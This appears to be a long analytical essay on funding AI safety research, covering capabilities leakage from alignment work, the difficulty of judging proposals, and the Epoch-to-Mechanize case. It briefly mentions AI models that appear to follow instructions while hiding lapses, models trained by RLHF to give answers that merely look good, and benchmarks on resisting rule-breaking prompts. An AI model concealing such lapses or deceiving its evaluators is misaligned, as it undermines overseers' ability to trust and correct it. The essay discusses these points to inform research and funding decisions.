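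Most of Linch's own examples also involved deliberate actions. Two founders of DeepMind started the company after becoming concerned about safety, and Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, their first funder. Checking every alignment paper for hazardous ideas would have prevented none of this. The donor was therefore right to suspect that the safety community had sped up AI, but these examples are weak evidence that its research advances capabilities.

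### The case for openness

The most detailed defence of publishing came in 2024, in reply to the LessWrong author who wanted alignment researchers to stop sharing ideas about AI. Several researchers answered that ideas that greatly improve capabilities are very hard to find. They said that most machine-learning papers achieve little, even though the people who wrote them were trying to improve AI. They added that some famous tricks worked for reasons other than the ones their inventors gave, and that many elegant ideas, including much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, turned out to be almost useless.

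If so, having an idea is worth much less than knowing that it works, and finding that out takes experiments. Capabilities researchers have their own favourite ideas and tend to ignore untested ideas from strangers. Outsiders also overrate the novelty of what they find, because the leading companies are far ahead and keep much of their work secret. A researcher who is too frightened to investigate an idea may never learn that it is old or wrong.

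Secrecy also harms alignment researchers more than it harms others. Someone who changes a model to improve its predictions can measure whether the change worked. Many alignment problems have no such test, so researchers depend on colleagues to point out mistakes. They also need shared software, which improves as thousands of people use it, report problems and fix them. One commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily. A researcher who publishes nothing earns no reputation for being right, which makes it harder to persuade anyone when it matters.

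Even these defenders make exceptions. One said that people who have found a simple trick for training models more efficiently, and tested it in small or medium-sized experiments, should think again before publishing. Ines is in roughly that position.

A former Conjecture researcher proposed a stricter test, under which an idea counts as hazardous only if there is strong evidence that it works on real systems at scale and advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper does. The idea must also be new to the field and have no bearing on safety. Under this rule Ines could publish, because her finding is also a safety fix. The rule seems too permissive, since the fix doesn't reduce the efficiency gain.

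Another researcher objected to the demand for evidence at scale, arguing that a piece of a theory of how the brain works might be a step towards very powerful AI without improving any current model, just as the first working rocket parts wouldn't have improved any aeroplane. This researcher would also consider who is sharing an idea and how, because a keynote speech or ready-to-run code spreads it much better than a stranger's comment. If capabilities researchers are likely to publish the same idea soon anyway, an alignment researcher can wait for them and work on something else.

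### What a factor of ten implies

The manager from ARC Evals guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that helps with it incidentally. Suppose there are 300 safety researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers, and that each produces 10 units of progress a year in their own field and 1 unit in the other. The safety researchers then add 300 units to capabilities and the capabilities researchers add 300,000, so safety work accounts for about 0.1% of capabilities progress and brings powerful AI closer by about nine hours a year. One grantee's share of that is under two minutes. The same grantee contributes 1/300 of what the safety researchers achieve in a year, or a little over a day of their combined progress.

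The numbers of researchers are invented, and the factor is a guess. The factor can't be right for everything, because in this example it would also mean that capabilities researchers produce ten times as much safety progress as safety researchers do. But even if the true factor were two, a grantee's share would be less than ten minutes.

The 2024 author has two reasons not to be persuaded. One is that most of what people call alignment research may bring a safe superintelligence no closer, in which case there is no day of safety progress to offset the two minutes of capabilities progress. One of the critics thought this was their main disagreement, and added that anyone who believes it should want to stop alignment research altogether, not just publish less of it.

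The other reason is that an average is a poor guide to rare discoveries. Suppose companies double the efficiency of training every year. Ines's change gives the same performance with a third less computing power, a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, which equals log₂ 1.5 or about 0.58 years of progress. If nobody else would have found it, publishing it moves the companies forward by seven months, as much as 170,000 average grantees would in a year. A funder can therefore accept the factor of ten and still not want Ines to publish.

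The critic asked for examples of alignment insights that had helped capabilities, or for a trusted third party to check any that were too dangerous to name.

### Human feedback and the first chatbots

The most common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted to solve the simple version of the problem before the harder one, in which people can't easily judge what an AI system has done. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

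In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would increasingly have adopted it anyway. He made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

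Habryka objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that the effect was equivalent to investing $10 billion in capabilities. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users and made it much easier to try, when people hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

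Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks. Habryka still thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it went directly towards very powerful systems.

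Within weeks, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for hostile replies. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. Habryka considered Sydney commercially unviable and concluded that RLHF had mattered a great deal. The evidence is suggestive, but nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Comparisons between OpenAI's own models could not isolate the effect of RLHF either, because the company might have changed the training data at the same time.

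RLHF probably helped turn chatbots into products sooner. Whether that did more harm than good depends on what safety researchers gained by having RLHF early, and both the harm and the benefit are smaller if companies would soon have invented it themselves. When a commenter made this point, Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters, and that the size of the benefit has to be compared with the size of the harm.

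Linch named RLHF as the strongest candidate for a harmful side effect of technical safety work and was a little worried about Constitutional AI for similar reasons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and AI feedback replaces some of the human ratings. Developers can state openly what they want from a model and supervise it on more examples than people could rate, but the method also makes a useful product cheaper to train. Linch did not estimate either effect.

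### Interpretability and new model designs

Interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, has sometimes helped people design new ones. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and continue it. That December, another group introduced H3, a new language model design, and wrote that Anthropic's work had inspired part of their analysis. When a text is ten times as long, a standard language model needs about 100 times as much computing for the step that compares words with each other, while H3 needs only a little more than ten times as much. H3 was followed by Hyena, whose designers also thanked interpretability researchers.

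*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post about the two papers, called this a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, but doubted that either design would shorten the time to powerful AI by much. One commenter said that none of the earlier papers they knew of that credited interpretability had led to an improvement that lasted as models grew. The discussion took place in 2023, too soon to know how H3 and Hyena would turn out.

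Another commenter replied that interpretability had done just as little for alignment, and that far more papers used it to improve models than to make them safe. Potts (2025), who studies interpretability, nearly agreed two years later in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts credited induction heads with leading to better models, including H3, and thought the field had not yet come close to making AI safer. Potts was defending interpretability and wanted more "concrete wins" in improving models, many of which a safety funder would have to count as leakage.

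The second commenter suggested a rule that a grant maker could use, which was to fund work on something specific to alignment, such as what a model values, before open-ended attempts to understand how models work. Others answered that open-ended work is more likely to reveal problems nobody knew about. An earlier post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, concluded that there was no general answer and the decision depended on how much each finding would help alignment and capabilities.

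RLHF, Constitutional AI and the work on induction heads all came from AI companies. An independent researcher has less computing power and a smaller audience, so a typical grantee probably poses less risk than these cases suggest.

### Tests of what models can do

Safety researchers also build tests that capabilities researchers find useful. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions meant to help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It has become a standard measure of capability, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used it as one. The confidential Epoch AI test that a Manifund regrantor funded also raised the worry that it would help capabilities researchers.

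Christiano made the case for publishing such tests in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that companies and governments that underestimate AI take too few precautions, and that outsiders learn the most from published results because the people building AI already know roughly what it can do. He guessed that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He also thought that part of any speed-up would be offset by slower progress later, because companies would use up the easy improvements sooner. For AI agents, a day gained now might mean about half a day lost later. Christiano had helped to start ARC Evals and wanted its results published. He did not consider his argument complete.

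### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation in those results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are the same, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. Higher scores on the safety benchmarks always mean safer behaviour.

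| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for experiments on supervising AI (QuALITY) | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Conversation that people like (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Equal treatment of different groups (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting human-written prompts meant to break the rules | −31% |
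| Not simply agreeing with the user (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer can raise those scores by training a bigger model and then present the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They list grant applications as one cause, because researchers have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work. A grant maker should therefore be wary of a proposal that promises only a better TruthfulQA score. More capable models flattered users more and knew more about weapons, so a grantee who reduces either is more clearly working against the trend.

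These correlations compare finished models, so they don't measure how much a particular piece of research advances capabilities. Even if a benchmark for Ines's problem didn't correlate with capability, her fix would still save a third of the computing power. A method could also make a model more truthful without making it better at anything else, even though more capable models tend to score higher on TruthfulQA.

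Newer studies show that results depend heavily on the choice of measure. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models will use dangerous abilities when they get the chance, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by scores on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had examined the same website, under an earlier name, as an *alignment* benchmark.

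Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models classify records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Overall accuracy, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model classified correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with general knowledge, down from 0.85 on the first nine models tested.

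This is a problem for the funding rule proposed in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), under which a fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities was below a set limit. With a limit of 0.4, the fund would have rejected an R-Judge project after nine models had been tested and accepted it after twenty. Independent researchers applying for a first grant would also usually have no results to measure.

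It would be more useful to test one model before and after a change, recording safety, general ability and computing cost each time. Ines's saving would show up in the computing cost. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends something simpler, that every alignment paper briefly assess whether its technique could help people misuse AI. A funder could ask grantees to cover capabilities leakage in that assessment and to send it in before they publish.

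### Solving the problems everyone can see

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, from November 2025, argues that safety work can do harm without leaking anything. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow a system's release while such a problem is obviously unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they don't notice or understand. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

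In Ines's case, this makes the safety fix a hazard too. Companies can see that a model which drops its safety instructions halfway through a task isn't ready for long tasks. Once she fixes that, a company can sell the model for such work, even if she never mentions the efficiency gain. Keeping the fix secret would prevent this, but the fix would then be useless.

Commenters doubted that leaders wait for obvious problems to be solved. One pointed out that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If obvious problems don't delay a release, solving them doesn't hasten it, and Dai's argument applies only to problems that do delay one. The same commenter worried that the argument would draw scarce researchers towards obscure questions that others had neglected for good reason. Christiano's defence of RLHF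 also applies here, since researchers may have to solve a visible problem to learn how to approach a hidden one.

Someone else thought that fixes for visible problems do harm mainly by making hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that look good to people, which can include bad answers that people don't recognise as bad.

Dai's argument is more persuasive as advice about which grants to make than as a reason to leave known faults alone. AI companies have the money and commercial incentive to fix faults that annoy their customers, so an independent researcher can add more by looking for faults the companies would miss. Publishing is the obvious way to make those faults known.

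### One outsider's idea when AI does the research

Most of these arguments date from a time when people did nearly all AI research. As of late 2026, AI systems do a growing share of it at the leading companies, which raises the value of an idea like Ines's in some ways and lowers it in others.

Publishing a researcher's efficiency saving gives a company a head start equal to the time it would have needed to find the saving itself. That might be a year if its staff had to find it, but only two months if its AI systems could. In the second case, withholding the saving would delay the company by only two months. That delay can still matter. If research runs six times as fast, two months bring as much progress as a year used to, while a parliament gets no more done in that time than before.

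Obscurity is now less likely to keep an independent researcher's published ideas from advancing capabilities. Defenders of openness partly assumed that capabilities researchers were too busy to read a stranger's post or test an unproven idea. A company can now have AI agents read research forums and test promising ideas on small models. Large experiments still need scarce computing power, so an idea that works only at large scale remains harder to exploit.

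According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. An AI agent could confirm Ines's efficiency gain by comparing two training bills. To confirm the safety fix, somebody would have to show that the model now follows the instruction throughout a long task, and hasn't just become better at hiding when it stops following it.

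## How well anyone can judge alignment research

Even if Ines had finished her safety fix, it would be hard to confirm that it works. A grant maker has to judge her project before she starts, and may never learn whether that judgement was right.

As with governance grants, the results that matter come late. A grant maker who funds a method for catching deception in much more capable models may wait years for those models to exist. If the models behave well, it will be hard to tell whether the method helped. Meanwhile, researchers disagree about what would count as progress, as they do over interpretability.

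Failures also tend to go unreported. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 experiments run through one American survey programme and found that researchers were about 60 percentage points less likely to write up a null result than a strong one. Alignment grantees have similar reasons not to report failures. If 20 of them test methods that don't work, and each has a 5% chance of a lucky result, on average one will have a success to report. A funder who hears only from that grantee will think the method is promising.

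### Problems that come with a score

Some alignment problems are much easier to judge than others. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) discusses "number-go-up tasks", in which anyone can check a numerical result. One example is making a model resist attempts to talk it out of its rules. It is much harder to put a number on whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

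AI systems are already good at alignment research whose results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures that public benchmarks can detect, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

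*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a form of research judgement on eight AI research tasks. A model chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The best model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight or very large.

frmsaul hopes that agents will take over the problems that come with a score and leave people the rest, including the choice of what to measure. Grant makers would then choose mostly among the projects that are hardest to judge.

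### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two safety research proposals. This first required measuring how far people agree with each other, which is at least as useful to a grant maker as the results for the models.

The researchers began with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as why defences that do well in tests fail against real attacks. Some questions were removed and others added, leaving 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all.

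Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who read it alone for about six minutes, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four minutes and revised their scores.

The first scores were almost useless for choosing between proposals. When one researcher preferred a proposal, another agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, researchers still agreed with those from the other pair only 49% of the time. Agreement was 68% among the judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion.

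For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Just 19 of the 353 preferences between proposals written for the same question qualified. Adding pairs from different questions brought the total to 166, and limiting how often any proposal could appear cut it to 92. Other researchers agreed with the label of which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time on these pairs.

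| Who chose | Agreement with the labels | Pairs out of 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% | 71 |
| Best model, Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 55 |
| Average of the 19 models | 52% | 48 |
| Lowest-scoring model | 41% | 38 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 46 |

Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, or nine pairs, either way, so Fable 5's true level could be anywhere from about 46 pairs, which is chance, to 64. Guessing alone would also produce almost exactly the range of scores that the 19 models covered. If 19 people tossed a coin for every pair, the best of them would on average get about 55 right and the worst about 37.

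Some signs suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% when it reasoned briefly to 60% when it reasoned at length. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs that came from different questions, but only about four of the other 18. On those 18, models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, although they were instructed not to.

Newer models have done no better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), Sarah Wang reported a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score slightly below 46 pairs isn't evidence that a model prefers worse proposals, because random guessing would score below 46 nearly half the time. But these models are far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, and that progress hasn't obviously carried over to judging proposals.

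The human figure is also uncertain. It is based on 85 pairs, because the second opinions were tied on the other seven, and it ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which surplus pairs are dropped. A stricter comparison, with researchers who had each scored both proposals, gives 83% on 50 pairs.

### What the labels measure

The labels record which proposal a researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the projects to see which taught more. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, so a model could do well largely by predicting the preferences of two people. The other researchers' agreement with them suggests their preferences aren't eccentric, but all ten researchers came from MATS or Constellation, a research centre, and may have learned the same mistakes.

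Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better and researchers make errors independently. Two researchers who each choose correctly with probability *q* will agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If they agree on 77% of pairs, each is right about 87% of the time, and if they agree on 53%, about 62% of the time. But if they share a mistaken theory of what matters, they could agree on every pair and be wrong about most of them.

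One reader objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models hadn't. This is a fair objection to comparing the two, but it makes the result more worrying for grant makers, who often read an application alone.

Transcripts of the discussions help to explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. More time or a specialist would fix many of these. More careful reading wouldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views of importance, novelty and feasibility.

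Linch thought that the head of the Long-Term Future Fund should have deep technical knowledge of alignment, without necessarily being one of the field's best scientists. That sounds right, but employing people who know the field well may not help a funder do better than the 77%, which already comes from specialists judging pairs they felt sure about. Grant makers also have to judge the pairs on which specialists hesitate, because those include most of the applications near the funding line.

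### Reviewers in other fields

Agreement among reviewers is also low outside alignment. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health. They asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 cancer research applications, with several reviewers for each. Scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about how much a given number of weaknesses should lower a score.

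The institutes had eventually funded all 25 applications, however, so the sample contained no really weak ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When Zero May Not Be Zero*, used data on the full range of real applications to show that agreement can disappear among the best applications even when reviewers distinguish good from bad across the whole pool.

In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where many alignment researchers publish, tested its review process by sending 166 papers to two committees that worked separately. Both accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. Each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. Committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rate would have rejected about three-quarters.

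The organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, when the conference was far larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would again have changed if the review had been rerun.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with how often the papers were later cited. The scores didn't predict citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Citations are a crude measure, but the result fits the other evidence that reviewers can recognise poor work much better than they can rank good work. These reviewers also had finished papers to judge, whereas a grant maker has only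 a plan.

### Drawing lots

If nobody can rank the better applications, a funder can remove the weak ones and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for one type of grant, meant for unconventional ideas. In *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding* (2020), Liu and colleagues surveyed the applicants. Of those who replied, 63% accepted the lottery for these grants, but only 40% wanted one for other grants. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, so any time saved was mostly the reviewers'.

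Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by lottery among applications that pass a quality threshold. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when a panel can't choose between applications at the funding line. There is still little evidence on whether lotteries lead to better or worse research.

An alignment funder using a lottery would have to remove potentially harmful projects before the draw. Otherwise a careless applicant with a dangerous project would have the same chance as everyone else. Removing those projects requires some of the judgement that a lottery is meant to avoid.

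The best argument for a lottery may be that a funder could use it to test its grants, since only luck separates the winners from the losers. Suppose 60% of winners and 40% of losers are still working on alignment two years later. With about 100 people in each group, a funder would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. BlueDot made more than ten times that many small grants in under a year. The comparison would show whether the money keeps people in the field, though somebody would still have to judge whether their work was any good.

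### What funders know about their own record

Funders have published few systematic reviews of their alignment grants. In *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?*, the researcher Nuño Sempere (2021) looked for public information on the fund's early grants. Sempere judged that nearly half had gone as well as expected or better, but found too little information to rate about a quarter of them. Because grants were measured against expectations, a modest project that went to plan could count as a success without making AI noticeably safer.

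By 2023 the fund was paying many people to train for the field, and a reader asked how many of them were doing useful work several years later. The managers had no public results to share. They said that light internal checks had been encouraging and that they were arranging fuller reviews, mostly with outside groups. They wanted outsiders partly to reduce their own bias, which was sensible because "success" meant moving into work the managers considered impactful, and they had already made the same kind of judgement when they awarded the grants.

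Outsiders could check only part of the record. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the recipients of 52 grants worth $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish reports on them. One manager said only a small minority of requests for privacy were about hazardous ideas.

Funders also struggle to learn from results when they have no predictions to compare them with. One manager guessed that the fund explicitly estimated a project's value in numbers for only 5 to 20% of grants, but it did score applications. A funder with such scores could test them with little effort by asking outside researchers to grade finished projects without seeing the original scores, then checking whether the applications it had scored highest turned out best. If they hadn't, the funder could stop spending time on fine distinctions between applications.

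### Applications written by AI

A clear, well-argued proposal used to be some evidence of competence, because it took knowledge and effort to write. Baig and colleagues had researchers score proposals written by an AI model, and 547 of the 1,071 ratings were 3 or higher. A 3 meant an idea that a research fellow might pitch over lunch. Only 20 ratings were a 5, the level of an experienced full-time researcher. A careful set-up filtered out the model's weak ideas, so an applicant who took less care would do worse. But the model was released in February 2026, and applicants now have better ones.

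Good style has also become less useful for judging research. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that complex writing used to go with stronger papers, but that in papers written with AI help, it went with weaker ones.

Some institutions have responded by limiting how much each person can submit. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health capped applications at six per lead investigator per year, after one person submitted more than 40 in one round. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their work, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still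 rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

The totals don't show how many of these papers AI wrote, and some of the growth may reflect more researchers. Either way, a grant maker can learn less from a list of recent preprints. A cap on applications per person would do little for a grant fund, because a large number of people could still send one each.

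Another response is to test judgement directly. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which about 394 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Possible grades included "Cheated", for misuse of AI tools. A grant maker could do something similar in a half-hour call by asking why the first experiment might fail and what the applicant would do next. That seems well worth the time for a $50,000 grant.

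### AI as a reviewer

AI can help reviewers without making the decision. In 2025 the machine-learning conference ICLR ran a randomised trial covering about 20,000 reviews, in which an AI system privately suggested ways to make reviews clearer or more specific. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. The trial tested whether reviews improved, but not whether the conference chose better papers.

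The case for letting AI choose between plausible alignment proposals is much weaker. In the test by Baig and colleagues, reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. A funder can average over both orders, but that removes only the inconsistency. Showing models examples of the researchers' earlier judgements helped some models but not others. Models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, so an AI reviewer given a funder's past decisions might just repeat its staff's preferences.

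Removing clearly unsuitable applications is a more realistic job for a language model, and MATS already uses one for its first screen. But applicants can run the same model on their drafts and revise them until they pass. Funders who rely on the same model will also tend to miss the same people, as do funders who phone the same referees.

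## Whether funded researchers keep to the purpose of the grant

Researchers can do exactly the work a grant was meant for and still leave the funder feeling cheated if they later use what they learned for something the funder would never have supported. The best-known case involves three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and got most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

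### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". Mechanize measured its potential market by the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two planned to stay for about another month.

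Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor". Other critics argued that safety donors had paid for the years in which the founders built their expertise and reputations, which they were now using to speed up AI.

The founders had been open about their opinions. In one recorded discussion, Besiroglu, Erdil and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, placed Epoch between academics, who they thought had good models but didn't take AI seriously, and the AI safety community, which they thought took AI seriously but lacked good models. In another, Barnett and Erdil debated for hours, and one listener thought they were almost openly mocking the traditional arguments about AI risk by the end. Epoch had also published their argument that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work, which became the company's premise.

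It is less clear what Epoch's donors believed they were funding. Epoch described its job as studying what drives AI and forecasting its effects, which is neutral on whether AI development should speed up. But in February 2023 it asked for money on the Effective Altruism Forum to fund its work until September 2025, and it was still recruiting there in December 2024. Readers could easily have assumed that Epoch shared the worries about AI that are common on the forum.

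Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, said he had helped found it to gather more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. In January 2025 he publicly called slowing down AI a mistake. He said he had tried to be open about his views, but that they had changed often and explaining every change took time.

One forum commenter asked whether an organisation in this position should offer to return unspent donations. For example, a progressive campaign group that moved to the centre shouldn't keep spending progressives' money on its new cause. The commenter thought the case against Epoch was weaker, because its views had shifted less and donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Sevilla pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read accounts of rapid AI progress, relied heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagreed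 with both.

A harsher critic wrote that the founders had "basically" taken Open Philanthropy's money to develop a start-up idea. When asked for evidence, the critic cited the founders' research on automation at Epoch, but found no sign that they had built the product there. The critic also agreed that Open Philanthropy had not knowingly funded the company.

### What the company has done since

Some people defended the founders by saying that Mechanize would probably fail, as most ambitious start-ups do. That was a reasonable guess in 2025, but the company did well.

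Mechanize makes training environments for AI agents that write software. Each environment contains a prompt, a working codebase and a grader that checks whether the agent completed the task (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, 2026). The developer uses the grades to train the agent. "We sell to the leading AI labs," the company wrote in its job advertisement *Software Engineering Intern* (2026). Anthropic was reportedly one of those customers, and Mechanize was offering engineers up to $500,000 a year (Dataconomy, *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents*, 2025).

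In early August 2026 Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology, in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. The deal was complete by September, and Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had joined Google DeepMind, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Business Insider. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive.

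The sum under discussion was more than four times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025, so funders can no longer dismiss the case as too small to matter. The sum doesn't measure how much Mechanize has sped up AI, because other companies sell similar environments and Google could have bought from them or built its own.

### Deceit, a change of mind and a wrong assumption

None of the critics in these discussions identified a promise that the founders had broken. The founders' public statements suggest that people who felt betrayed had assumed they held views they never claimed. Sevilla, by his own account, changed his mind. A funder would need different checks for misreading an applicant's views, for an applicant who later changes their mind, and for one who lies.

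| What happened | What a funder could notice | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant lied about their aims | They tell colleagues something different | Ask former colleagues, and get the aims in writing |
| The applicant changed their mind | Nothing when they apply | Ask again before each payment |
| The funder assumed too much | Public posts and interviews contradict the assumption | Read them, and ask the applicant directly |

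Reviewing what an applicant has published takes little time. One forum user got through three long podcasts with Epoch's staff within a week and came away very confident that the founders rejected the usual safety arguments. A grant maker considering a multi-year grant could do the same. It would also help to ask applicants in writing, "If this work turned out to be useful for building more powerful AI, would you want to use it for that?" Accelerationists would say yes if they were honest, and otherwise their false answer would at least be on record.

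A funder could easily misuse the answers by supporting only forecasters who are worried about AI, and would then get pessimistic forecasts. Forecasting needs people who will report that a danger is smaller than donors believe. Funders could keep supporting sceptics for work that is useful whatever the researcher believes, such as public data on AI progress, and be stricter about work that involves unpublished methods.

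Planning for researchers to change their minds is harder, because good researchers sometimes ought to. A grantee could agree to tell the funder about any change that would have affected the decision to fund them, and the funder could agree to pay for a few months of winding down the work. Without the funder's promise, grantees who depend on the money would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

### Where trained researchers end up

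The Mechanize founders are only three people, so funders also need to know what funded researchers usually go on to do. In 2025, MATS looked for public profiles of the 292 people who had finished its programme before that year and found 242. About 80% of those worked on AI safety and 10% on capabilities, although only around six people did capabilities work at a leading AI company. Most of those who did neither had moved into fields such as teaching, consulting and trading.

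If none of the 50 missing people worked on safety, the share would fall to about 66%, and if all of them did, it would rise to 84%. Even the lowest figure suggests that most people stay, at least for the first few years.

How MATS defines safety work matters more. About a quarter of the alumni in safety worked for companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Someone who thinks those companies' safety teams mainly help sell their products would count these alumni differently. A count in early 2025 might also have included the founders of Mechanize as working in safety, because they worked at Epoch.

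Nobody outside MATS seems to have published a comparable count. The nearest thing to an independent check is Nuño Sempere's review of early Long-Term Future Fund grants, which looked at whether projects had gone well, not at grantees' later careers. An outsider could repeat the MATS count of 292 people in about three working days, at five minutes a profile.

### Whether refusing a grant sends people to AI companies

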